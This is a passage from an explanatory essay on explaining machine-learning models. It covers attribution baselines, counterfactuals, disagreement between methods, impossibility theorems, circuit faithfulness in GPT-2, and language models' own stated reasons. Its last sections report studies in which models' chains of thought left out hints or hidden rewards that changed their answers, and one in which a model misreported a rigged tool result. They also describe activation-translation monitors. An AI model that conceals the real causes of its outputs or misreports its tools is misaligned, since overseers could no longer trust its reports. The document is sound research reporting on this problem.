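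Merrick and Taly found a similar effect of the baseline in a model trained on data from the lending company Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When he was compared with all applicants, whose scores averaged 0.14, the number of accounts he had recently opened contributed 0.10, while his credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When he was compared only with accepted applicants, whose scores averaged 0.05, those three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the three features had played no part in the rejection. Merrick and Taly therefore want the person asking to choose the baseline deliberately. A student who wonders why grading software gave her a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather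 than with every essay.

When the baseline is a whole group, the attribution is an average over comparisons with each member, so opposite effects can cancel out. The applicant's income adds 4 points compared with a neighbour whose income is 1, but takes off 4 compared with somebody whose income is 5. The average of the two is 0, although her income matters in both comparisons. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 to a prediction of 210, yet it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

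*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out another difficulty with averages. It reads Shapley values as answers to "Why this output rather than the average output?", and notes that there may be no possible case with the average output. If a lender approves 60% of applicants, the average decision is 0.6, but each applicant can only receive a 1 (approved) or a 0 (rejected).

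A method also needs a rule for filling in the features it treats as absent. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a removal company's model recommends hiring every man and nobody else. It ignores whether applicants are good at lifting, but all the good lifters in the data are men. Suppose we want to explain why it recommended a man who lifts well. One version of SHAP fills in the absent features from people who share his other features, and attributes 0.05 each to lifting and being male. Another fills them in from everyone in the data, and attributes 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting.

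The first version measures how much our expectation of the output should change when we learn each fact about him, and the second measures how much the output depends on each fact. So they give different kinds of reason. Somebody checking the model for sex discrimination needs the second, because the first makes it look as if half of the recommendation were based on ability.

### The nearest approved case

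A counterfactual method searches for the case most similar to the applicant's that would have got the loan. To do this it needs a measure of distance between cases and a list of the changes it may make. Our applicant is 4 points short. Suppose that applicants' incomes typically differ by 2, their credit histories by 8 and their debts by 1. Then four reasonable settings give four different results:

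| Distance measure | Permitted changes | Nearest approved case |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | Any | Debt of 2.67 |
| Straight-line distance | Any | Income of 3.57, credit history of 2.29 and debt of 3.14 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical difference | Any | Credit history of 6 |
| The same | Any except credit history | Income of 5 |

The first measure favours debt because each unit of debt is worth three points, more than a unit of anything else. The third favours credit history because a change of 4 is only half the typical difference between applicants, while a fall of 1.33 in debt is more than the typical difference.

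All four answers are true, and each compares her with a different approved applicant. We could use any of these applicants as the baseline for an attribution. With the first as the baseline, her debt would account for the whole gap of −4, and with the third, her credit history would. So the main difference between the two types of method is that we give an attribution method its baseline, while a counterfactual method searches for one. The result of that search depends on the distance measure and the permitted changes, so whoever sets them chooses the foil, perhaps without realising it.

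Restricting the changes a search may consider can also hide discrimination. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but deliberately doesn't tell her that she would have got it if she were a man. A search that holds sex fixed would never find the second counterfactual. Holding sex fixed is sensible if she wants to know what to do next, and for the same reason the hospital team excluded features that doctors couldn't change. But if she wants to know whether the lender discriminates against women, holding sex fixed hides the answer.

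### Real and apparent disagreements

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four said that the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable, since LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives Shapley values. But most still expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

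Attribution methods need not agree if they answer different questions. The simplest method is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. For the lender's formula, the gradient is 2 for income, 1 for credit history and −3 for debt, so it ranks debt first, income second and credit history last. The attribution against the average applicant ranks them in the opposite order. The model is a one-line formula and both calculations are exact, so neither complexity nor error explains the disagreement. The gradient measures how one more unit of each feature would change the applicant's score, while the attribution measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between her score and the average applicant's.

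Attributions can differ in sign for the same reason. Our applicant's income counts in her favour when we compare her with the neighbour and against her when we compare her with the average applicant. One of the data scientists had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement". It may have been, but the two explanations may also have used different comparisons.

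Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the method that multiplies the gradient by the input. But each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with each method in the second. We would expect this if the gradient and SmoothGrad answer a question about small changes and the other two answer a question about a baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that multiplying the gradient by the input is a rough, one-step version of Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

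Sometimes two outputs disagree because at least one is wrong. To check, we can write each output as a full statement about the model, including the baseline and the other settings, and ask whether both statements could be true. "Replacing her debt with the average applicant's would leave her score unchanged" and "Reducing her debt by one unit would raise her score by 3" can both be true, so they are not rival answers. But if two programs both report Shapley values for the lender's formula with her brother as the baseline, and one gives debt −6 while the other gives −4, at least one must be wrong. We can settle it by changing her debt to 2 and running the model, which raises her score by 6.

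Rivals like these occur because most software estimates Shapley values from a sample. With 100 random comparisons, Merrick and Taly's estimate for the hour of the day in the bicycle model was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With all the test data, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Two people who drew different samples could easily have disagreed about the sign while answering the same question.

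Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Researchers have since proposed several remedies. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This may make a model easier to work with, but if the methods answer different questions, their agreement isn't evidence that either answer is correct.

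More recently, *GRANITE* (2026) tries to define disagreement more carefully. It counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they explain the same model behaviour and measure the same type of influence, such as that of single features. An explanation of one prediction therefore can't disagree with an explanation of the whole model. But *GRANITE* still counts different ways of filling in absent features as a source of disagreement, although the hiring example suggests that these can also answer different questions.

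Sarpong and Commey are stricter. They list five settings and express each as a question, such as "Compared to what?" for the baseline and "What does feature absence mean?" for the rule that fills features in. They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their settings. This warning is useful but slightly too strong. If two methods shared every setting and calculated exactly, they would usually agree, and any remaining difference would indicate a software error. We can also learn about a model by deliberately varying the settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which tests methods on a model that detects floods in radar images, notes that different baselines can reveal complementary aspects of what a model has learned and so help answer different scientific questions.

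*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) argues that we should trust an explanation more if several methods produce it, provided that the methods have the same explanatory goal and don't also agree about cases that ought to have different explanations. These conditions are right, but the paper's example of a goal, explaining an individual decision, is too broad, because the gradient and the Shapley value both do that and yet rank our applicant's figures in opposite orders.

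### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail completely at a task people often use them for. These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a group). They are also linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

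The task is to infer from the attribution how the model behaves near a given case, for example whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. The first lender's score equals the applicant's income. The second lender's score rises by 2 per unit of income until it reaches 8 at an income of 4, then falls by 1 per unit. With either lender, an applicant with an income of 6 scores 6 and someone with no income scores 0, so completeness requires both attributions to be 6. But earning a little more would raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second, and she can't tell from the attribution which lender she is dealing with.

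Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any case and any attribution value if the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks typically are. They measure success by sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it) and specificity (the chance of correctly ruling it out when it doesn't), in each case for the least favourable model. Anyone who relies on a complete and linear attribution is limited to

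specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which somebody could match by tossing a coin.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't establish how well the methods work in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

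For both lenders, an attribution of 6 is the correct answer to "What accounts for the difference between my score and that of someone with no income?" The gradient (+1 for the first lender and −1 for the second) answers the question about a small raise. It can mislead her about a large one. If her income were 3, the second lender's gradient would be +2, yet a raise to 8 would lower her score. The theorem therefore shows that people go wrong when they use Shapley values to answer a question about nearby changes, not that the values themselves are wrong.

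Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the results. Each unit of debt our applicant pays off would add 3 points to her score, but the same reasoning would imply that her debt has no effect on it, because the debt's attribution against the average applicant is 0.

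Later results concern what happens when developers train a model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly related to each other, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. By "complete" they mean that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up. (They describe the 2022 theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both properties.)

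The proof starts with two features that carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce two equally good models that each rely more on a different feature. A faithful and complete ranking has to put the features in opposite orders for the two models, so it can't also be stable, which would require the same order for both. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, if a model is retrained 20 times, income could rank as the most important feature in about half of the runs and the ratio of debt to income in the other half. They propose averaging each feature's importance score over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable.

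Whether this is a problem depends on the question. If our applicant asks why the lender's model refused her, she is asking only about that model, so the explanation doesn't need to be stable across models. A regulator who asks which features matter in models trained on these data is asking about all of those models, and a tie is the right answer to that question. A ranking based on the averaged scores would be wrong for the applicant, because it might not accurately describe any of the models, including the one that refused her.

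Caraker and colleagues rank features by their importance to a whole model, but the same thing happens with individual predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features, and in 8.0% they shared none. The paper regards both explanations as mathematically correct, which is reasonable because each is about a different model. An applicant may still feel that something is wrong if one model's explanation would lead her to change her income and another's her debt. She could then ask why the lender used this model rather than an equally accurate one, which an attribution for either model can't answer.

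### Do all the algorithms answer one question?

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, take a much narrower view of what explanation algorithms can answer. The paper comes partly from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). It imagines Alice, whose spam filter has flagged an email, and lists seven questions that she might reasonably ask. It then eliminates all but one:

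| Alice's question | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| What distinguishes spam from normal emails? | It is about the world, and the algorithms explain models. |
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | The answer requires knowing how developers created the filter, which the algorithms ignore. |
| How does the filter work? | The same |
| Does it work like the filter I used before? | The answer is trivially no, because two complex models hardly ever work the same way. |
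| Why does it disagree with me? | The answer is trivial for a similar reason: nobody expects Alice to classify emails as a complex model does. |
| What distinguishes the emails labelled as spam from the others? | Explanation algorithms help only by answering the next question. |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other emails? | It remains. |

Renftle and colleagues generalise the last question by asking how a simple function of interpreted attributes could stand in for a machine-learning model. An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and talk about, such as the sender's address, unlike one of the hundreds of numbers a filter might use to encode an email. Answering the question involves two challenges: approximation, which means finding a simpler function that behaves much like the model, and translation, which means expressing that function in terms people understand.

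The argument usefully corrects claims that explanation algorithms produce trust or fairness, and much of it is right. A feature attribution doesn't tell Alice what spam is or how developers trained her filter. But counterfactuals are hard to fit into the argument. Renftle and colleagues initially accept that one could answer "Why did the filter classify this email as spam?" by changing a few words until the filter lets the email through. They later eliminate the question on the grounds that answering it requires knowing how developers created the filter. That is true only if Alice wants a reason from the filter's training history. If she wants to know which words made the difference, she can edit the email and run the filter again.

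They could reply that counterfactuals, like feature attributions, are local approximations of a model. This is partly right, since "You would have got the loan with a debt of 2.67" suggests a simple function for people with the applicant's income and credit history, which predicts refusal if their debt is above 2.67. But the two kinds of answer can succeed or fail independently. The false rule comparing debt with income is simple, uses interpreted attributes and represents the model perfectly when judged only on the applicant, her relatives and her neighbour. It fails as an answer to "What would get me the loan?", as she found out when she reapplied. The counterfactual answers that question correctly but gives almost no information about how the model treats anyone else.

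Shapley values don't fit well either. Renftle and colleagues cite SHAP and Integrated Gradients as popular ways to approximate a model near a given input. If that were their purpose, they would fail at it, because Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can't even tell from the attributions whether the output rises or falls near that input. They work better as answers to questions about a baseline.

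There are at least three questions here that don't reduce to one another. All of them still require an answer translated into terms the person asking can understand. Telling Alice that her email would have passed if its 212th number had been lower is accurate but useless to her, whichever question she asked.

### State the question, then score the method

This suggests that evaluators should write down the question before running an explanation method, including which model and output it is about, what the comparison is, and what kind of reason would answer it. They should then decide how to check an answer against the model before scoring the method.

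For our applicant, one such question is "Which would raise my score more, one unit less debt or one more unit of income?" Under the formula, the answer is debt, since one unit less adds 3 points and one more unit of income adds only 2. The gradient correctly ranks debt first, while the attribution against the average applicant gives debt 0 and ranks income first. The attribution against her brother also ranks debt first, but only by luck, since the one against her sister ranks income first. If the question is instead "What accounts for the gap between me and the average applicant?", the gradient is a poor answer because it ranks debt first even though she and the average applicant have the same debt. Which method is better depends on the question, so a single ranking from best to worst would be meaningless.

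Bilodeau and colleagues followed this procedure in their experiments. To find out whether increasing a feature would raise the output, they made 20 copies of each case, varied the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the average output for the higher and lower values. This gave them a correct answer that didn't depend on any explanation method. They add that once someone has defined the task this precisely, it may be simplest to skip the explanation method and query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels in an image, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided its output can't change too abruptly. Boge and Mosig similarly argue in *Put it to the Test* (2025) that the outputs of explanation methods must be testable to contribute to scientific understanding.

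One objection to the rule is that it lets researchers choose a question that their method can answer. In the extreme case, a program that prints random numbers would pass if the question were "Which numbers did this program print?" Some existing evaluations come close to choosing the question to suit the method. Sarpong and Commey mention a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output, which every complete method passes automatically. Schuster and Boge quote a complaint that researchers define the properties their own method optimises and then judge other methods by the same standard, so that benchmarks become "advertisement space".

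The rule does allow that, but passing this way means very little. Nobody wants to know which numbers the program printed, and a company that advertised the pass would have to say what the question was. The rule works best when someone other than the method's developer chooses the question. Question banks can help with this because they record what users wanted to know before anyone had picked a method. A developer whose method fails on those questions can still argue that it answers a different one, but then has to find people who are asking it.

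The bank's entries are still too vague to use directly, since "Why was I refused?" doesn't specify a baseline. A lender could choose the average applicant as the baseline because it would rather blame an applicant's credit history than defend the heavy weight it puts on debt. Stating the baseline in the letter wouldn't prevent this, but it would help the applicant notice. If the letter said "Compared with our average applicant, your credit history lowered your score the most", she would know the baseline and could write back to ask for a comparison with her brother.

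## Internal mechanisms and models' own explanations as answers

A feature attribution can show the applicant how much each of her figures contributed, but not how the model got from those figures to a refusal. In the lender's formula, every step is already visible. With a language model, researchers have to trace the network's internal steps or read the reasons the model itself generates.

### One circuit, step by step

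A circuit is a set of components and connections inside a network that researchers claim is mainly responsible for some behaviour. In a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, the components are usually attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Someone who looks for a circuit is asking in what way the model produces the behaviour, which is a how-question in Cross's sense.

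The most studied circuit is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early language model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe how the original researchers tested it:

1. They chose a behaviour. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 continues with "Mary".
2. They chose contrasting prompts, which had the same form but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence settles which one should come next.
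3. They ran the model on the first prompt, but overwrote the activation (the numerical output) of every component outside the circuit with its average over the contrasting prompts. Only the circuit still carried information about John and Mary.
4. They measured the change. The network gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the researchers compared Mary's lead over John in the altered network with her lead in the intact one.

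The result is the circuit's faithfulness score:

faithfulness = 100 × (lead in the altered network) / (lead in the intact network)

If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the intact network and by 3.5 in the altered one, the score is 87.5%. Wang and colleagues got 87%. A negative score would mean that the altered network ranked "John" above "Mary".

Researchers usually find a circuit by swapping the activations of one component at a time. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the swap can go in two directions. Putting a component's activation from the contrasting prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting its normal activation into a contrasting run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two attention heads can each supply the right name, removing only one changes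 nothing, but restoring only one is enough to bring the answer back.

### How the replacement sets the foil

Replacing an activation with one from a contrasting prompt removes only the information that differs between the prompts. Both prompts above call for a person's name, so a component that represents this has nearly the same activation for each, and the replacement preserves that information. The circuit therefore answers the question "How does GPT-2 produce 'Mary' rather than 'John'?"

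Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros instead. That also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. This changes the question to something closer to "How does GPT-2 produce 'Mary' rather than any other word?" The replacement value is part of the question, just as the baseline is for an attribution. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology" (ablation is overwriting activations to remove their effect).

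Zero is a poor replacement value if the aim is just to remove information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. But a value from another prompt can add new information. Miller and colleagues also re-tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the activations with averages, the model was correct about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never correct, because the replacements pointed to the other athlete's sport.

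Swapping activations between contrasting prompts can also miss components that matter. Suppose half the prompt pairs are in English and half in French. A component that tracks the language affects the next word, but it has the same activation for both prompts in a pair, so swapping within pairs never reveals it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives this as a reason to use averages over many prompts, which produce more complete circuits.

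These choices greatly affect the score. Miller and colleagues re-tested the GPT-2 circuit with several reasonable settings, and some scores were above 100% or below 0%. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole components raised the score considerably. Using single contrasting prompts instead of averages lowered it, and so did overwriting activations at every word instead of only at the positions outside the circuit.

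The score also depends on whether we average the leads or the scores for each prompt. Suppose Mary's lead falls from 4 to 3 on one prompt and rises from 1 to 2 on another. The average lead is 2.5 before and after, which gives a score of 100%. If we instead calculate a score for each prompt (75% and 200%) and average those, we get 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave lower scores for their circuit and hid how much the score varied from prompt to prompt.

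Two settings can give different circuits and both be right, because they can correspond to different questions. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that were compiled from a known program instead of trained. In one, a connection carries only information about each character's position in the sequence. Replacing the activations with zeros destroys that information, but replacing them with activations from another prompt preserves it, because the third character is third in every prompt. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and marked down three search algorithms for missing it. But the algorithms replaced activations with ones from other prompts, or approximated this. When Miller and colleagues marked them against the circuit that this replacement requires, all three found it perfectly.

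A later paper, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), accepts the point. It measures how much its results depend on the replacement used and does not assume that one circuit is right for every replacement.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

The replacement is part of how researchers state the question, but stating it is not enough, because it also changes the conditions in which the circuit has to work. The components that remain receive inputs they might never get in normal use, and a circuit can score well because it handles those inputs.

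Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They started from published circuits and made rivals of the same size by swapping some components or connections for others. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its next-word probabilities matched the intact model's. They then compared this score with how often, on new prompts, the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model or, for one task, an acceptable answer.

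That task is to complete a range of years. If a war began in 1732 and the text continues "to 17", the next two digits should be above 32. When Geng and colleagues used activations from other prompts to compute the faithfulness score, it ranked the worse of two rival circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs. With zeros, it did so in 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher was right 25.5 percentage points less often than its rival, on average.

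The second figure partly reflects a change of question. Geng and colleagues always used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was really better, so a score based on zeros measures something different and could be expected to disagree. The 4.4% is harder to explain this way, and errors were more common among circuits produced by real search algorithms. With activations from other prompts used throughout, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the algorithm. Some of these errors may arise because matching a model's probabilities is a slightly different task from matching its answers. But when Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent errors, the ranking reversed in 96 of them, which is good evidence that the artificial conditions contributed.

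### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Suppose researchers agree on the behaviour, the contrast and the replacement. There may still be more than one explanation that passes every test. A very small network shows how. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It calculates two intermediate values:

u = A + B
v = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0
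output = u − 2v

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, u shows whether at least one input is 1, v shows whether both are, and the output combines them into "at least one, but not both". On another reading, u already contains the answer, since it equals 1 exactly when the output should be 1, and the last step passes that answer on. Both readings fit every row of the table.

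An intervention can distinguish the two readings. Suppose we run the network with both inputs at 1, so that u is 2 and v is 1, and then change u to 1, its value when only one input is 1. The first reading predicts an output of 0, and the second predicts 1. The network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which is closer to the first reading's prediction. Researchers score a proposed algorithm by how often it and the network agree after swaps like this one.

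But a different form of the second reading, "the first step works out the answer and the last step passes it on", can also get a perfect score. If we treat u and v together as a single variable, "the answer", and always swap both, the output changes exactly as predicted.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same function as the toy network above. Many different circuits within it reproduced its behaviour without error, and each circuit had several consistent interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly, each in several different groups of neurons.

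Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Explanations that are incompatible in this sense don't necessarily contradict each other. Claims about what two different groups of neurons represent can both be true, and a network might carry out a calculation in two ways at once, although the two ways can't each be the only mechanism.

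In larger models, circuits that look different may not be different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word that followed the same sequence earlier in a text. They divided words into four groups by how common they are, then searched each model for a circuit three times with each group and three times with a mixture that sampled words by frequency, which produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were systematically larger, but this may not mean that the models copy rare words by a special method. Connections that appeared only in one group's circuits also helped with the other groups, and in every model except the smallest, a core that most of the groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

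They tested their method on small transformers they had trained on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and it detected the difference. So the negative result about rare words is fairly convincing, although they didn't look for differences inside individual components.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides how much the circuits vary. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones. Testing the larger set of connections but reporting the smaller one is an example of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

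*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any neural network perfectly if we allow arbitrary translations between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input and a flexible enough translation can compute whatever the algorithm needs from them. In experiments, candidate algorithms matched even networks with random weights nearly perfectly. An explanation that fits an untrained network as well as a trained one can't describe what the trained network learned, and the translation presumably does most of the computation.

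Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple translations, typically linear ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a variable in a non-linear way, although some small networks do. The restriction is therefore reasonable for language models, but it relies on an assumption about how they store information that the swapping test can't confirm.

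So a researcher who has found a circuit that passes should call it a mechanism for the behaviour, not yet "the" mechanism. Finding one mechanism is often sufficient. If an engineer wants to know whether a component affects an output, several overlapping circuits may all give her the same answer. But to prevent the behaviour by disabling one circuit, she needs to know whether another can take over. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could drop the uniqueness requirement and ask only that an explanation support predictions or control. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests may not let researchers control the behaviour reliably.

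### Ranking explanations by their virtues

When several explanations pass the same tests, they can still be compared on other virtues. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) propose a framework of such virtues, taken from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The Bayesian virtues concern how probable an explanation makes the evidence and how plausible the explanation was before the evidence was considered. Those associated with Thomas Kuhn include consistency, simplicity, broad scope and leading to new discoveries. David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The fourth tradition, which goes back to Hempel, values general laws.

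Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare methods by which of these virtues each takes into account, and single out compact proofs as promising. With this method, a researcher uses her understanding of a model's mechanism to prove that the model will perform at least to a certain standard. For example, to prove that the lender's formula refuses everyone with an income of at most 3, a credit history of at most 2 and a debt of at least 4, we could check every combination. But if we know that the score rises with income and credit history and falls with debt, we only need to check the most favourable case, which scores 6 + 2 − 12 = −4. Understanding the mechanism made the proof short, and the proof would have failed if we had misunderstood it.

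This rules out explanations that merely sound good, and it rewards simplicity without giving up accuracy. A faithfulness score alone can't do that, since the whole network always scores 100%. But a compact proof answers a question about how a model behaves over a range of inputs, and our applicant wants to know about one refusal. The other virtues don't settle which question to answer either. And the simplest of several algorithms doesn't have to be the one a network uses, because training rewards good outputs and doesn't require the steps to be easy to describe.

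### A model's stated reasons

Asking the model is much easier than analysing its circuits. Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they will also give reasons afterwards when asked. These reasons read like answers to a why-question. To test whether they are correct, researchers change one factor in the prompt and, if the output changes, check whether the stated reasons mention that factor.

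In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. They then looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

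The problem persists in newer models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions that offered a reward for even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They warn that the behaviour is brittle, so the exact rate means little.

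These tests have a built-in foil, which is the answer the model gives without the hint. Researchers can therefore ask why the model gave one answer rather than the other, but a user who sees only one of the two runs can't. In the test with odd numbers, nobody asked the model for its reasons, so although its output left out the cause, it did not give a false answer to a why-question.

A letter can also give a good justification for a decision while omitting one of its causes. Suppose the lender uses a language model to decide on applications and write the letters, and our applicant's letter gives her debt as the reason for refusal. An auditor changes only the postcode in her file, and the model approves the loan, so the postcode made a difference and the letter left it out. The debt may have made a difference too. To find out, the auditor has to restore the postcode and lower the debt. If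 the model still refuses her, the letter is wrong about the cause. It could still give a sound reason for refusing her, if she really can't afford the loan, and a careless appeals panel might uphold the decision on that basis without learning about the postcode.

In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The arithmetic justifies 491. As far as they could trace it, the cause was that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and this earlier result influenced the output more than the tool's did. A user who wants to check the answer needs the justification, while a developer who wants to know why the model misreports its tools needs the cause.

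### Turning activations into text

The evidence about the earlier result came partly from a new method. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation from the model under study and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

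FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic explains in its summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, that it can't directly check whether a description is accurate, so it counts a description as good if the reconstruction is. This standard doesn't require the description to be true, and in principle the two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions. But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentions. On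 average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. Themes were more reliable than details, and statements were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

On its own, such a description answers the question of what information the activation carries, but not whether that information affected the output. To test that, the researchers used a poem in which Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

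The descriptions can also point to a different kind of explanation, based on the model's training history. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they found some. They got the hypothesis from the descriptions, but the evidence for it came from the training data.

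### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors on its models that are built on such translation tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

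Some researchers, such as Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, are more hopeful about mechanisms. His working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) is that most neurons are understandable as they are. From preliminary checks of a 32-billion-parameter model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. If he is right, the components of a circuit will be much easier to interpret. But knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a reply, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists behaviour that unfolds over many words as one of the things circuit analysis handles badly.

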